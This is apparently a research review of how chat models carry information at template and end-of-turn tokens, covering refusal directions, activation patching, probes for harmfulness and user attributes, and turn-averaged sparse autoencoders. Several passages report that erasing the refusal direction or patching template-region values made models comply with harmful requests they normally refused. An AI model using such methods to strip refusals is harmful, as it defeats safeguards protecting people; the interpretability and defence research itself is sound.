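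In OLMo-3, many parts of the model also contribute to the refusal signal. The most important attention head accounted for 11.7 per cent of the effect, and the top 67 heads together accounted for 80 per cent. In Gemma 3 27B, by comparison, five heads carried most of the information about the rhyme.

### Which part fine-tuning adds

The judgement of harm and the decision to refuse seem to have different origins. Reblitz-Richardson followed OLMo-3 through training, using its published intermediate versions. Directions that distinguish moral from neutral text were stable by the end of pretraining, and after fine-tuning they still had a cosine similarity of about 0.76 to their original versions. The chat model's refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to the direction computed the same way in the base model. Suitably matched random directions rarely exceed 0.070, about half that value,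 so the base model had at most a weak forerunner of the refusal direction.

However, a low similarity doesn't prove that the base model's direction is useless. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, adding the base model's refusal direction to a partly fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B made it refuse 85 per cent of inputs, more than when the same direction was added to the base model. The direction worked less well in the finished chat model. Fine-tuning may therefore have built on something already present in Llama, even if it created most of the refusal direction in OLMo-3.

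If refusal information at the markers is much stronger in a chat model than in its base model, fine-tuning may have taught the model to compute the refusal decision there. This would not show that the model also learned from fine-tuning to store a description of the prompt there.

### A decision does not require a summary

A model could handle refusal with very little information at the markers. If the last content token encodes that a request is harmful, the markers can attend to that token and combine this information with whatever else affects the decision. The last prompt token then needs only enough information to choose between "Sorry" and "Sure". Swapping the markers between a refused request and an accepted one could therefore switch refusal on or off even if the markers held only one bit of information about the reply.

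One measurement suggests that markers do hold less than ordinary words. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many dimensions the activations vary in with the participation ratio:

$$
\text{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}
$$

Each λ is the variance along one principal direction. If the variance were spread evenly over ten directions and absent from the rest, the ratio would be 10. In four chat models, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 at the marker where he measured refusal. At content tokens, it was above 33 in the three models for which he gives a comparison. He describes this marker as the token before the assistant header, which would be the end-of-turn token in Llama 3's format. But he also calls it the last position before the model commits to a reply, which fits the last prompt token better.

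A low ratio doesn't prove low capacity. Differences between the words themselves would raise the ratio at content tokens. The ratio also gives most weight to directions with large variance. In OLMo-3, the refusal direction was among the tenth of directions with the least variance, yet erasing it eliminated refusals. The ratio could miss other information about the prompt just as easily.

The last prompt token holds more than a decision about whether to refuse. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a probe there to distinguish ten kinds of harm, using only harmful prompts so that detecting harm wouldn't help. It reached an average AUROC of 0.937 on new prompts, versus 0.497 with shuffled labels. The probe already scored 0.903 at the first block, which suggests that much of this information comes from individual words that attention picks up immediately, before the model could have done much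 to assess the prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also found that refusal directions for different kinds of harm were very similar. For the hate, harassment and violence category, the average cosine similarity was 0.89, compared with 0.6 for that category's harmfulness direction. This seems to conflict with the previous result, but both can be true, because a large shared signal makes the directions similar, while a probe can still use the small differences that remain.

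Those differences may affect how the model refuses more than whether it does. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests that were too vague or beyond the model's abilities. The directions were distinct, but steering with any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused. The paper attributes this to a core of refusal features shared by all the categories, along with features specific to each category that influence the style of the refusal.

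To test whether the end-of-turn token stores more than the model's decision, researchers need two prompts that lead to the same decision. Suppose a model refuses to help one user forge a passport and another copy a house key without the owner's permission. Researchers could patch the end-of-turn token's activations from the passport request into the key request, and start the reply with "Sorry, I can't help you". The decision is the same for both prompts, so it couldn't explain any change in the rest of the reply. If the model went on to mention passports, the subject of the request must have come from the end-of-turn token.

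## Refusal and the template tokens as a group

Experiments on refusal and template tokens usually compare requests the model refuses with requests it accepts, and usually change several tokens at once. Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a series of these experiments in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*. They hypothesised that chat models decide whether to refuse largely from information gathered in the "template region" (the template tokens between the user's words and the reply), and that models rely on this region too heavily. This reliance might explain why people can so often get models to accept harmful requests.

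The team tested six chat models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. In the Gemma and Llama 3 models, the template region has five tokens, from the end-of-turn token to the last prompt token. In Llama 2 and Mistral, it has only a closing instruction tag, so results from those two models aren't evidence about the end-of-turn token. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same token length, so that each template token has the same position in both prompts.

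### Attention shifts towards the markers

Leong and colleagues added up the attention weight that each head at the last prompt token gives to each part of the prompt, and compared harmful requests with harmless ones:

$$
\alpha_R=\frac1N\sum_{\text{prompts}}\;\sum_{i\in R}a_{T,i},\qquad
\delta_R=\alpha_R^{\text{harmful}}-\alpha_R^{\text{harmless}}
$$

Here *R* is a part of the prompt, *T* is the last prompt token and *N* is the number of prompts. A positive δ means the head attends more to that part when the request is harmful.

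The heads with the largest shifts tended to move attention from the user's words towards the template region. For example, one head in Llama 3 8B attended mainly to "tea" when the request was about types of green tea, but mainly to the word "assistant" in the reply's header when the request was about getting round plagiarism detection.

Averages over all heads show a large difference between two of the models.

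| Part of the prompt | Shift in Llama 3 8B | Shift in Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens before the user's words | +0.005 | +0.153 |
| User's words | −0.050 | −0.178 |
| Template region | +0.045 | +0.025 |

In Llama 3, about 90 per cent of the attention that the user's words lost went to the template region. In Llama 2, only 14 per cent did, and most of the rest went to the first token of the sequence. Heads often attend to that token when they have nothing to add to the output, so many of Llama 2's heads may have stopped drawing information from the prompt.

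The attention results don't establish any of the four claims. An attention weight determines how much of a value vector a head copies, but it doesn't show what the vector contains. The template region also includes the last prompt token, so any attention from that token to itself counts toward the region's total.

### Swapping the values at the markers

For a causal test, the researchers patched the values that attention copies from one position to another. They ran a harmful request but, in chosen heads, replaced the values in one region with those from the matching harmless request. The other region kept its original values. They never patched the last prompt token, because they measured the result there:

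$$
m=h_T\cdot\left(\mu_{\text{harmless}}-\mu_{\text{harmful}}\right)
$$

Here *h* is the final-layer activation at the last prompt token, and each μ is its average over one group of requests. A higher score means the model is closer to complying. The score separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an average accuracy of 98.7 per cent. But like the refusal direction, it can't distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

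When Leong and colleagues patched the template values in a few important heads, the score moved substantially towards that of the harmless request. Patching the values at the user's words did much less, and in most models a wide gap remained even as they patched more heads. They show the effect sizes only as curves.

This supports the use claim, and therefore the presence claim, for the markers before the last prompt token as a group. It also avoids one weakness of the Gemma 2 swap between base and chat models. Both sets of values come from the same chat model, so a signal that is identical in every conversation can't explain the effect.

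When the user's words were patched, the markers still held information from the original words, so the patch changed only what the last prompt token got from the words directly. Its weak effect suggests that the signal to refuse reaches the last prompt token mainly through the other markers, not that the model ignores the words.

Patching doesn't prove that refusal depends on the template tokens, because the patched markers conflict with the user's words. Zhao and colleagues regard their deletion experiment as support for the hypothesis, but it doesn't prove dependence either. The claim about origin is also unproven, because Leong and colleagues didn't test any base models.

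In a finer experiment, the team patched one marker in one layer at a time, from the harmful request into the harmless one. Patching markers before the last prompt token had the strongest effects, mostly in the middle layers. Information about whether to refuse therefore seems to pass through earlier markers before reaching the last one. The researchers don't discuss the end-of-turn token separately in these results, so its share of the effect is unclear.

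#### A maths problem in the wrong reply

The researchers also patched the values while the model wrote its reply, this time at every template position, including the last prompt token. For each model, they chose the proportion of heads to patch by trying 10 to 90 per cent on a separate set of requests. The models then complied with many harmful requests that they normally refused.

The content of the replies is more informative about summaries than the number of refusals. The new values came from unrelated harmless requests, so if the models had taken the topic from the markers, their replies should have been about something else. Most replies still addressed what the user had asked. Changing the markers' values changed whether the models refused, but they apparently still took the topic from the user's words.

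Several replies contained unrelated material. Llama 3 8B began its answer to a request for tips on bullying with "A simple math problem!" and then returned to bullying. Leong and colleagues think that information from the other request had leaked into the reply. The template region can evidently hold more than a decision to refuse or comply. But the leaked information may not have come from a summary, because the patched positions included the last prompt token, which may have held the opening words of a reply to a maths question.

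### Adding a check during the reply

The team trained probes for harmfulness at each of the five markers in Llama 3 8B. At all five positions, including the end-of-turn token, the probes gave lower harmfulness scores to harmful requests that the model went on to accept. This is evidence that the property is present at each marker, but the property may be whether the model will refuse rather than harmfulness.

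Leong and colleagues then tried to "detach" the safety mechanism from the template region. They took a probe direction *d* from the markers and applied it to the activation *h* at each token of the reply:

$$
h_i\leftarrow
\begin{cases}
h_i+\alpha d & \text{if } h_i\cdot d>\lambda\\
h_i & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

If the activation scores above the threshold λ, the reply looks harmful, and adding *d* with strength α pushes the model towards refusing. The probes that worked best on replies came from the last prompt token in both models tested, at layer 13 in Llama 3 8B and layer 23 in Gemma 2 9B.

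The researchers tested the check on three sets of reworded harmful requests. With it, Gemma 2 9B's compliance fell from 89 to 0 per cent on the first set, from 62 to 6 per cent on the second and from 94 to 12 per cent on the third. Llama 3 8B already refused everything in the first set without the check. Its compliance on the other two fell from 30 to 3 per cent and from 57 to 16 per cent.

The name "Detach" overstates what this method does, because it leaves the model's weights and its original decision at the markers unchanged and adds a second opportunity to refuse later. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't remove the learned shortcut, so the result doesn't test dependence. It does show that a direction found at the last prompt token also distinguishes harmful from harmless text elsewhere.

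### Inserting the header again

The check above is applied to the ordinary words of a reply. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) instead inserted template tokens into the middle of the reply and read the activations at those tokens. They call everything between the user's words and the reply the "assistant header", so in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 the header starts with the end-of-turn token. Inserting the header ends the unfinished reply and prompts the model to begin another.

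They trained linear probes to distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones every 25 tokens in the first 500 tokens of each reply. At each point, they compared the activation at a token of the inserted header with that at the last ordinary token of the reply.

The header probes were more than 99.5 per cent accurate on held-out conversations across the model families, which also included Llama 2, Mistral, DeepSeek and gpt-oss. A probe that always answered "harmless" would have scored about 67 per cent, because two-thirds of the replies were harmless. Probes on the last ordinary token were consistently and substantially less accurate, but the researchers report that comparison only in charts.

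The harmful and harmless replies came from different sources, which may have made the task easier. A specially fine-tuned GPT model wrote the harmful replies, while the harmless ones came from real conversations and an existing dataset. A probe could therefore do well partly by detecting the GPT model's style. Style is unlikely to explain everything, because the probes also flagged harmful replies that the tested models wrote themselves, and rarely flagged harmless ones. It also does not explain why the header gave better results than an ordinary token in the same text.

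#### Which token works best

The researchers varied which tokens they inserted in Llama 3.1 8B. The role name "assistant" often gave the clearest separation, sometimes better than the header's final token. Inserting only the end-of-turn token or only the word "assistant" worked far better than inserting a line break.

This is direct evidence that an end-of-turn token can hold information about the preceding text. But the inserted token ends the model's own reply, and the probe's label describes that reply. Showing the same for a property of the user's message would require a separate test.

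#### From a readable signal to a refusal

The inserted header also changed what models did. When Gemma 2 9B was 500 tokens into a harmful reply, it later refused at most 1.3 per cent of the time on each of four collections of requests. After the researchers inserted the header, it refused 79 to 94 per cent of the time. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the same procedure led to refusals at most 0.6 per cent of the time, so whether the header triggers a refusal depends on the content.

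The probe identified harmful replies almost perfectly in the DeepSeek model, but inserting the header produced fewer refusals in that model than in better-aligned ones. The activation can therefore differ between harmful and harmless replies even when the model doesn't refuse.

### A stored summary or a fresh reading

A model might assess the user's message once, near the end of the message, and store a summary in the markers there for later tokens to retrieve. Alternatively, it could compute the same assessment on demand from the surrounding text. A probe at the marker can't distinguish these cases, because the marker's activation contains information about the prompt in both.

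Zhang and colleagues' results suggest a fresh reading. In Llama 3.1 8B, they examined activations at the word "assistant" after replies of different lengths. Harmful and harmless cases overlapped at the start of the reply and separated more clearly as it grew longer, whereas activations at the last ordinary token became harder to separate. They compared the activations after reducing them to two dimensions, which can exaggerate or hide a separation.

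The original header comes before the reply, so causal attention prevents its activations from changing as the reply grows. The clearer signal at the new header must therefore come from the added text, even if the probe partly detects the style of the harmful replies, since that style is also part of the reply. The new header could still get this information from partial summaries at full stops within the reply rather than from every word.

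A case study of Gemma 2 had a similar result. Seven internal features associated with refusal were almost inactive throughout a harmful reply, then became active at the inserted header, mainly at the word "model" and the line break after it. The model seems to assess the text when the format signals that a new reply is due. However, the study used only one prompt, and the tool that identified the features was trained on the base model.

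Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, provide further evidence that template tokens do more than pass on an earlier judgement. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports probe scores for refusal at each position in such models. In models that performed poorly on safety tests, the score dropped sharply at the template tokens just before the answer. In better-aligned models, it changed little or rose. These tokens close the model's thinking rather than the user's message, but something that happens at them evidently changes the refusal score.

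None of this rules out a stored summary of the user's message, because a model could store one and still make a fresh assessment at a new header. To distinguish the two, researchers could choose a property that only the prompt reveals, such as the requested language. They would write a reply that contains no clue to it, insert a second header and measure the property at that header.

| Change to the run | Prediction if the new header retrieves a stored summary | Prediction if it reads the prompt afresh |
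|---|---|---|
| Original markers carry activations from a prompt with a different property | The reading changes to the other property | The reading barely changes |
| New header cannot read the original markers | The property disappears | The property remains |
| New header can read the original markers but not the user's words | The property remains | The property disappears |

All three tests need a control for the reply's own tokens, because these tokens could copy the property from either source and pass it on. Researchers could also block the new header from reading the reply's tokens.

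### Other tokens can play the same part

If the model rereads the context whenever it is about to reply, the mechanism shouldn't depend on one particular marker. Leong and colleagues tested this informally in Gemma 2 2B with two requests, one about making a bomb and one about making a cake, both ending in a quotation mark. Patching the quotation mark in the middle layers had a large effect on refusal, much like patching the markers. They tested only one pair of prompts, but the result suggests that an ordinary closing token can carry the same information.

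*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) compares how chat models process malicious and normal questions from layer to layer. The gap between the two kinds of question changed across layers in much the same way whether the prompt used a plain instruction format or the model's own template. The models could evidently distinguish the two kinds without their usual template tokens.

*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) reports another example, in which some attention heads focus on the blank space between the markers of an empty thinking section when a request is harmful. Removing those heads reduced refusal more than removing random ones. The blank space comes after the user's message, so it can hold information about the request, but this experiment doesn't show whether it holds anything beyond the signal to refuse.

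### From refusal to other content

Refusal is an unusually favourable case for finding information at the markers, because the model usually has to decide whether to refuse before the first word, which often reveals the decision. Zhang and colleagues attribute the strong signal at the header to repeatedly training models to refuse at the start of a reply.

Training puts less pressure on the model to gather the rest of a prompt's content at the markers. If a user mentions a city that the reply doesn't need until its third sentence, the model can read the name from the user's words at that point. The replies that stayed on topic after Leong and colleagues replaced the template values fit this account.

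Properties that affect the reply from its first word, such as its language, format or tone, are more likely to behave like refusal. Even for these, the markers might hold only what the model needs to begin, and the model might get the rest from the prompt or the reply so far as it generates later words.

Leong and colleagues' comparison of the two regions could directly test whether the findings on refusal extend to prompt content in general. Researchers would take pairs of harmless requests that differ only in topic, patch the values at either the user's words or the markers, and score reply words well after the opening. The findings wouldn't extend if patching the markers changed the refusal decision but only patching the user's words changed the topic.

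## Facts about the user: one token or the whole turn

Facts about the user can affect the whole reply, while refusal is more closely tied to its start. For example, a model that infers that the user is a child may use simpler words throughout. The clues to the user's age may be spread over several messages. The model could collect these clues at the end-of-turn token, or they could leave traces at many later positions, with no single token holding a summary.

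### Age, gender, education and status

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of User Are You?*, studied four attributes of the user in several open chat models:

- age (child, adolescent, adult or older adult)
- gender (female or male)
- education (some education, high school, or college and above)
- socioeconomic status (lower, middle or upper)

Real conversations with labelled users are scarce, so the researchers had ChatGPT and Llama play users with different attributes. Linear probes could then predict those attributes from the models' activations.

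The team's earlier experiments on Llama 2 Chat used two sets of probes. For the "reading" probes, the researchers added the start of a reply, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activation at "is". The "control" probes, trained for steering, used the activation at the end of the user's last message. Llama 2's format has no separate end-of-turn token like those in Gemma and Llama 3, so neither set of probes used one.

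The next table compares these probes with a classifier from *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) that was trained on the wording of the same conversations. It counts words and short strings of letters, and does not use a language model.

| Attribute | Guessing | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 96% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 91% | 92% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 93% | 97% |
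| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 95% | 96% |

The reading probes are two or three points more accurate than the control probes, but the two kinds differ in more than token position. The words added for the reading probes prompt the model to name the attribute, so the activation at "is" has to help predict a word such as "young". The control probes are almost as accurate without that prompt.

The last column is a more serious problem. Garg measures how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe recovers:

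$$
U=\frac{\text{probe accuracy}-\text{wording accuracy}}{1-\text{wording accuracy}}
$$

For the reading probe on gender, this is about a quarter. For the control probes it is negative on all four attributes, so a simple word count predicts the attributes better than these probes do. The model may still have inferred the attributes, but these accuracies can't show it, because the synthetic users' word choice already reveals them.

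Some of those verbal clues are specific to the model that simulated the user. When Garg trained the wording classifier on users simulated by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users simulated by Llama 2 Chat, its accuracy was 88 per cent for age, 76 per cent for gender and 90 per cent for socioeconomic status. Chen and colleagues also applied their gender probes, without further training, to comments by real Reddit users who had stated their gender, and the probes were right 89.5 per cent of the time. Quirks of the synthetic conversations can't easily explain that accuracy. Testing a wording classifier on the same comments would show how much the probe adds.

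In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) also found directions for user demographics in four open models, using clues such as names and occupations.

#### What steering changed

Chen and colleagues then shifted activations along the probes' directions and compared how the model replied to 120 user requests. The shift had the same effects on the replies as stating the attribute in the prompt. As they gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the model suggested increasingly expensive items.

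These steering results are better evidence than the probe accuracies that the model has a usable representation of the user, but steering can't show where the model normally stores it.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, an informal follow-up on Llama 3.2 3B, used probes on the last token to track the model's estimate of the user's age when a different user took over the conversation. If the conversation mentioned the switch, the estimate changed immediately. Otherwise, it typically changed in about one turn. The new estimate could be a summary stored at the end of the latest message, or it could be recomputed from the conversation.

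### Comparing the end-of-turn token with other positions

Many experiments can't help locate a summary because they measure only one token position. For example, *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) used activations from only the last prompt token to study how Llama 3.3 70B represents the user's expertise.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) compared several token positions in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, but they studied a property of the model rather than the user. They had Gemma 3 27B choose which task to complete from each of many pairs, and used its choices to score how much it favoured each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained linear probes to predict a task's score from the model's activations when it received that task alone.

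The best correlation with the scores of unseen tasks was about 0.83 at the end-of-turn token, the word "model" in the reply's header, and the last prompt token, with differences of about 0.01 at most. Averaging over the content tokens gave a visibly lower correlation. In Qwen 3.5 122B, the two later tokens gave slightly higher correlations than the end-of-turn token.

Wording explains less here than it did for the user attributes. Gilg and colleagues also trained probes on vectors from a separate text-embedding model, and these predicted the scores less accurately. But the average over content tokens is a weak baseline for the markers, because it includes activations computed before the model has read the whole task. A probe on the last content token would have been a fairer comparison.

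*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does include that position. The study used a Qwen3 model and prompts that ended with either a short-term or a long-term choice. A probe distinguished the two kinds of prompt with 99.2 per cent accuracy at the last content token and about 93 per cent at the last prompt token. The average difference between them had a length of 30.3 at the content token and 2.6 at the last prompt token.

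Some of that difference may arise because the final word varies between prompts, while the last prompt token is always a line break. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that markers are the best place to read a property just because they come after the whole message. The paper doesn't include the end-of-turn token itself in the comparison.

#### Patching the end-of-turn token

Gilg and colleagues also patched activations while Gemma chose between two tasks. They report that the end-of-turn token plays an important causal role in the choice, mostly in the middle layers. This is one of the few results that support the use claim for the end-of-turn token in particular.

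As with refusal, though, the patched token may carry only a decision about how the reply begins and little about the tasks themselves.

Their other interventions show that a probe's accuracy is only loosely related to how much the model uses the direction it finds. In Gemma, they added the preference direction to one task's content tokens and subtracted it from the other's. Varying the strength moved the chance of choosing the favoured task from about 1 to 99 per cent. In a small pilot on Qwen 3.5 122B, the probe was more accurate than in Gemma, but steering had about a fifteenth of the effect. Removing the direction from every token in Gemma left 98 or 99 per cent of its choices unchanged, so the model doesn't need that one direction to choose.

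### What the user believes, several turns later

A fact that the user mentions early in a conversation is a better test of storage, because the model may need it much later. Kamdar (2025), in *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, tried this in a small informal study of Qwen3-8B with weights compressed to four bits.

The study used 121 factual claims, many of them common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. GPT-5-mini simulated users who believed a claim, disbelieved it or were unsure. Each combination of claim and attitude had four conversations, for a total of 1,452. Kamdar instructed the simulated users not to state their belief outright.

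He trained probes to predict what the user believed and whether the claim was true. One set of probes used the last token of the message that revealed the belief. The other used the last token of a later message, after three to six turns on unrelated subjects and a neutral question that returned to the claim. He split the data by claim, 70 per cent for training and 30 per cent for testing, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing what users had said about a particular claim.

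| Property and position | Probe | Wording alone |
|---|---|---|
| User's belief, first message | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| User's belief, later message | 81.7% | 57.9% |
| Truth of the claim, first message | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| Truth of the claim, later message | 78.3% | 54.5% |

In the first message, most of the probe's success could come from the wording. After the unrelated turns, the probe scores almost 24 points higher than a simple word-count baseline. The model's activations at the later message therefore contain information about the earlier belief in a form that word counts don't capture.

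#### Carrying the belief forward or looking it up

Kamdar then tested how the belief reaches the later message. He blocked the probed token from attending to the words in the first message that revealed the belief, in every layer and attention head. He also retrained the probes under the block, in case the information had only changed form. Their accuracy on the user's belief fell to between 38 and 40 per cent, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers. Accuracy on the truth of the claim stayed above 80 per cent, so the block hadn't damaged the activation in general.

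As Kamdar describes it, the block only stopped the final token from reading the revealing words. The markers after the first message, the model's first reply and the later turns could still read them. If the final token had relied on a copy of the belief stored in any of those places, the probe should have kept much of its accuracy. The result suggests that the model looked up the original words when the subject came up again.

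This is evidence against the model keeping such a fact at the first end-of-turn token and retrieving it from there, but it doesn't rule out a stored copy. The probed token came at the end of a user's message, and tokens in the reply might attend to different positions. There may also be a copy that the model ignores when the original is available and would learn to use only with more training. It would help to probe the first end-of-turn token, then block the final token from attending to that position alone.

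Kamdar's attempts to change the model's behaviour were inconclusive. He took the difference between layer 21 activations for believing and disbelieving users and added it at the final user token, but the replies didn't change reliably. His patching runs often produced nonsense, possibly because of a bug. The directions that separated believers from disbelievers differed greatly between claims, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.15. He takes this as a sign that the model has no easily accessible direction for belief. However, each claim had only four conversations per attitude, so random variation would lower the similarity even if the model used one shared direction.

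The test set had only about 36 claims, and all the results come from one compressed model and simulated users. The blocking result is large enough to be worth repeating on a bigger model with real conversations.

### Averages over a whole turn

If information about a conversation is spread over many positions, averaging the activations should preserve it. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, used this idea to make sparse autoencoders more practical for long conversations. A standard sparse autoencoder describes each token separately, so a long message yields thousands of active features. Theirs describes only the average over a turn:

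$$
\bar x=\frac1{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}x_t
$$

Here *T* is the set of tokens in the turn and *x* is the activation at each one. The researchers trained both kinds on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations. Each had 32,768 features, with 128 active on average.

In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The standard autoencoder's features identified digits and numerical reasoning. The turn-averaged features also identified a wrong answer to a number puzzle.

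For a broader comparison, the researchers had Claude write descriptions of the features and of 2,000 turns. To get one list of features per turn from the standard autoencoder, they ranked its features by either total or peak activation across the turn.

| Test | Turn-averaged | Standard, ranked by total | Standard, ranked by peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right text out of ten | 73.9% | 87.0% | 95.0% |
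| Win rate for the most complete description | 87.9% | 60.2% | 67.0% |
| Similarity to a description of the turn | 0.663 | 0.647 | 0.617 |

The standard features are better for recognising a particular text because they pick out its unusual words, while the turn-averaged features describe its subject, style and purpose more fully. The result of the second test depends on how the researchers prompted the AI judge. In a separate check, the turn-averaged features won 83.1 per cent of comparisons, but only 49.1 per cent when the researchers supplied the start of the judge's answer. The turn-averaged features also won the third test, which doesn't use a judge, by a small margin. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which includes a summary of the work, describes its contents as preliminary.

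#### Why averaging favours repeated information

Suppose a direction for "the user wants a formal reply" has a strength of 1 at every token of a 200-token turn. Its average strength over the turn is also 1. If the direction appears only at the end-of-turn token, with a strength of 10, its average strength is 10 divided by 200, or 0.05. Averaging therefore preserves traits that recur across a turn but almost erases a trait that appears at a single token, even if it is very clear there.

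The method's success fits the view that broad traits are spread over many positions. It doesn't show whether the model also keeps a concentrated copy, because the method would mostly miss one. A model could do both. In Gemma 2, for instance, some features that only the chat model represents are active mainly at template tokens. Der and colleagues recognise that models may gather information at particular tokens, but leave the effect on their averages for later work.

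For these tests, the researchers trained the autoencoders on the model's replies, at layer 19 only. Autoencoders trained only on replies had 1.5 to 3 times as much error on users' messages as on replies, so the findings may not carry over to what users write.

A more direct test would be to train two autoencoders with the same number of features, one on the average activation over each user message and the other on the activation at the end-of-turn token alone. Both methods supply one activation per message. If the second autoencoder described the messages as completely as the first, that would support the idea that the end-of-turn token stores a broad summary.

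### When a probe detects position

An activation also contains information about where its token is in the conversation. In an informal experiment on a small Llama model, linear probes estimated how far each token was through a round (one user message and one reply). The scale ran from 0 to 0.5 over the user's message and from 0.5 to 1 over the reply. The experiment used 50 invented conversations of five rounds each and probed layers 7 to 13 of the model's 16.

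One type of probe treated progress through the round, *φ*, as a straight line. Another treated it as a circle, since each round leads into the next, and predicted two coordinates:

$$
\left(\sin 2\pi\varphi,\ \cos 2\pi\varphi\right)
$$

Both probes did better than always predicting the average, by about the same amount. When the experimenter shuffled the activations among the tokens, neither probe did better than the average. The linear probe tracked progress through replies smoothly but was less precise within the users' messages, which supplied far fewer tokens.

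The experiment doesn't show that the model uses this information. Llama also encodes each token's position when it computes attention, so if rounds are similar in length, a probe could be detecting position instead of whose turn it is. Anyone probing a marker faces the same practical risk in either case.

An end-of-turn token always comes at the end of a message, but the length of the message and the number of earlier turns can still distinguish one prompt from another. Suppose the children in a dataset write ten words per message and the adults write forty. A probe at the end-of-turn token could then appear to detect age when it detects only how many tokens came before. Counting particular words might not reveal the problem. Researchers can match message length and the number of earlier turns across the groups, or check how well those two numbers alone predict the label.

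A probe trained on the last content token may fail at the end-of-turn token because the two positions have different average activations, even if both encode the user's age in the same direction. Subtracting each position's average activation before applying the probe removes this difference.

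## Blocking access to the prompt's own words

If a model has already copied the information it needs from a message into other tokens, it should still perform well without access to the message's own words. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, tested this on few-shot prompts, which contain a few solved examples of a task followed by a new question. Their models lost very little accuracy when the new question's tokens couldn't attend to the examples' content words, but much more when the researchers deleted those words from the prompt.

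### Solved examples with their content hidden

In one task, the model sorts news articles by topic. The prompt gives an instruction and four examples, each consisting of "Article:", the text, "Answer:" and a topic such as "Business". It ends with a new article and the word "Answer:". The researchers divided most of the tokens in the examples into three types:

- template tokens, meaning the wording around each article ("Article:", "Answer:") and the line breaks
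- stopwords, meaning punctuation and common words such as "the" and "of"
- content tokens, meaning the other words of the article

"Template" here refers to ordinary text that the researchers wrote around the examples, not to the markers of a chat format.

The model first processed the examples normally, so each token in them could attend to everything before it. The researchers then restricted which example tokens the new question's tokens could attend to. The question's tokens could always attend to the question itself, the instruction and the examples' answers. The table gives average accuracy on six classification tasks for four base models.

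| Condition | OpenLlama 3B | Llama 7B | Llama 13B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples in the prompt | 19.5% | 25.6% | 19.0% | 54.6% |
| New question reads content tokens only | 34.3% | 41.2% | 38.0% | 47.9% |
| New question reads stopwords only | 53.2% | 56.7% | 55.4% | 72.3% |
| New question reads template tokens only | 56.9% | 70.9% | 70.7% | 79.2% |
| New question reads template tokens and stopwords | 57.1% | 72.8% | 70.6% | 80.1% |
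| Content words deleted from the examples | 44.3% | 54.9% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| Full access | 58.0% | 74.8% | 70.4% | 81.6% |

Hiding the content tokens lowered scores by at most 2 points. Scores were far lower when the question had access only to the content tokens than when it had access only to the template tokens, although there are many more content tokens. When Bai and colleagues limited access to the same number of tokens in each condition, scores were lower with content tokens than with tokens chosen at random from the whole prompt.

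#### Why deletion costs more

Whether the content words are hidden or deleted, the new question can attend to the same template tokens and stopwords. When the words are only hidden, those tokens have already attended to them, so a line break after an article about a radio company can hold information about business news, for example. Deleting the words keeps them from influencing those tokens at all. The two conditions differed by 5.5 to 17.9 points, and Bai and colleagues conclude that information had moved from the content words to the tokens around them.

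Some of that difference may instead arise because deletion leaves examples with little more than "Article:", a few commas and an answer, which could confuse a model. Replacing each article with an unrelated one would keep the text natural.

The amount of information that moved may also be small. Earlier work that the paper cites suggests that examples mainly convey the possible answers, the kind of text and the format. A template token might therefore store that the task is to sort news by topic, and almost nothing about the article before it. Accuracy on the new question can't show whether the token stores only this or a summary of the article.

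#### Whether the models need the template tokens

Hiding the template tokens reduced average accuracy by 24 to 38 points in the four models. However, the researchers counted line breaks as both template tokens and stopwords, and hid them whenever they hid either type. Accuracy was much higher when they left the line breaks readable. The line breaks themselves therefore seem to be important, which fits the findings on rhyme in Gemma 3 27B.

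Gemma 3 4B barely needed the template tokens. On three of the tasks, it averaged 81 per cent without them and 86 per cent with only those tokens. Its stopwords must have held much the same information, since content tokens alone gave only 18 per cent. These figures call for some caution because the paper reports identical results for two different conditions on all three tasks.

Deleting the template wording from the whole prompt reduced accuracy to zero in every model size. Restoring only the last prompt token returned accuracy to its original level, so the models had lost their cue to answer rather than the information in the examples. Deleting chat markers could also remove that cue.

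#### Chat models and the latest message

In the full version of their paper, first released in 2024, Bai, Huang and colleagues repeat the test on two chat models. Llama 2 Chat 7B averaged 76 per cent when the question could attend only to template tokens, and 28 per cent when it could attend only to content tokens. The 13-billion-parameter version averaged 72 and 38 per cent. The Llama 2 base models showed the same pattern, so fine-tuning for chat didn't create it. In one exception, the larger chat model did slightly better with content tokens on a task about classifying questions. The researchers suspect that fine-tuning had taught it to gather information at words such as "who" and "when".

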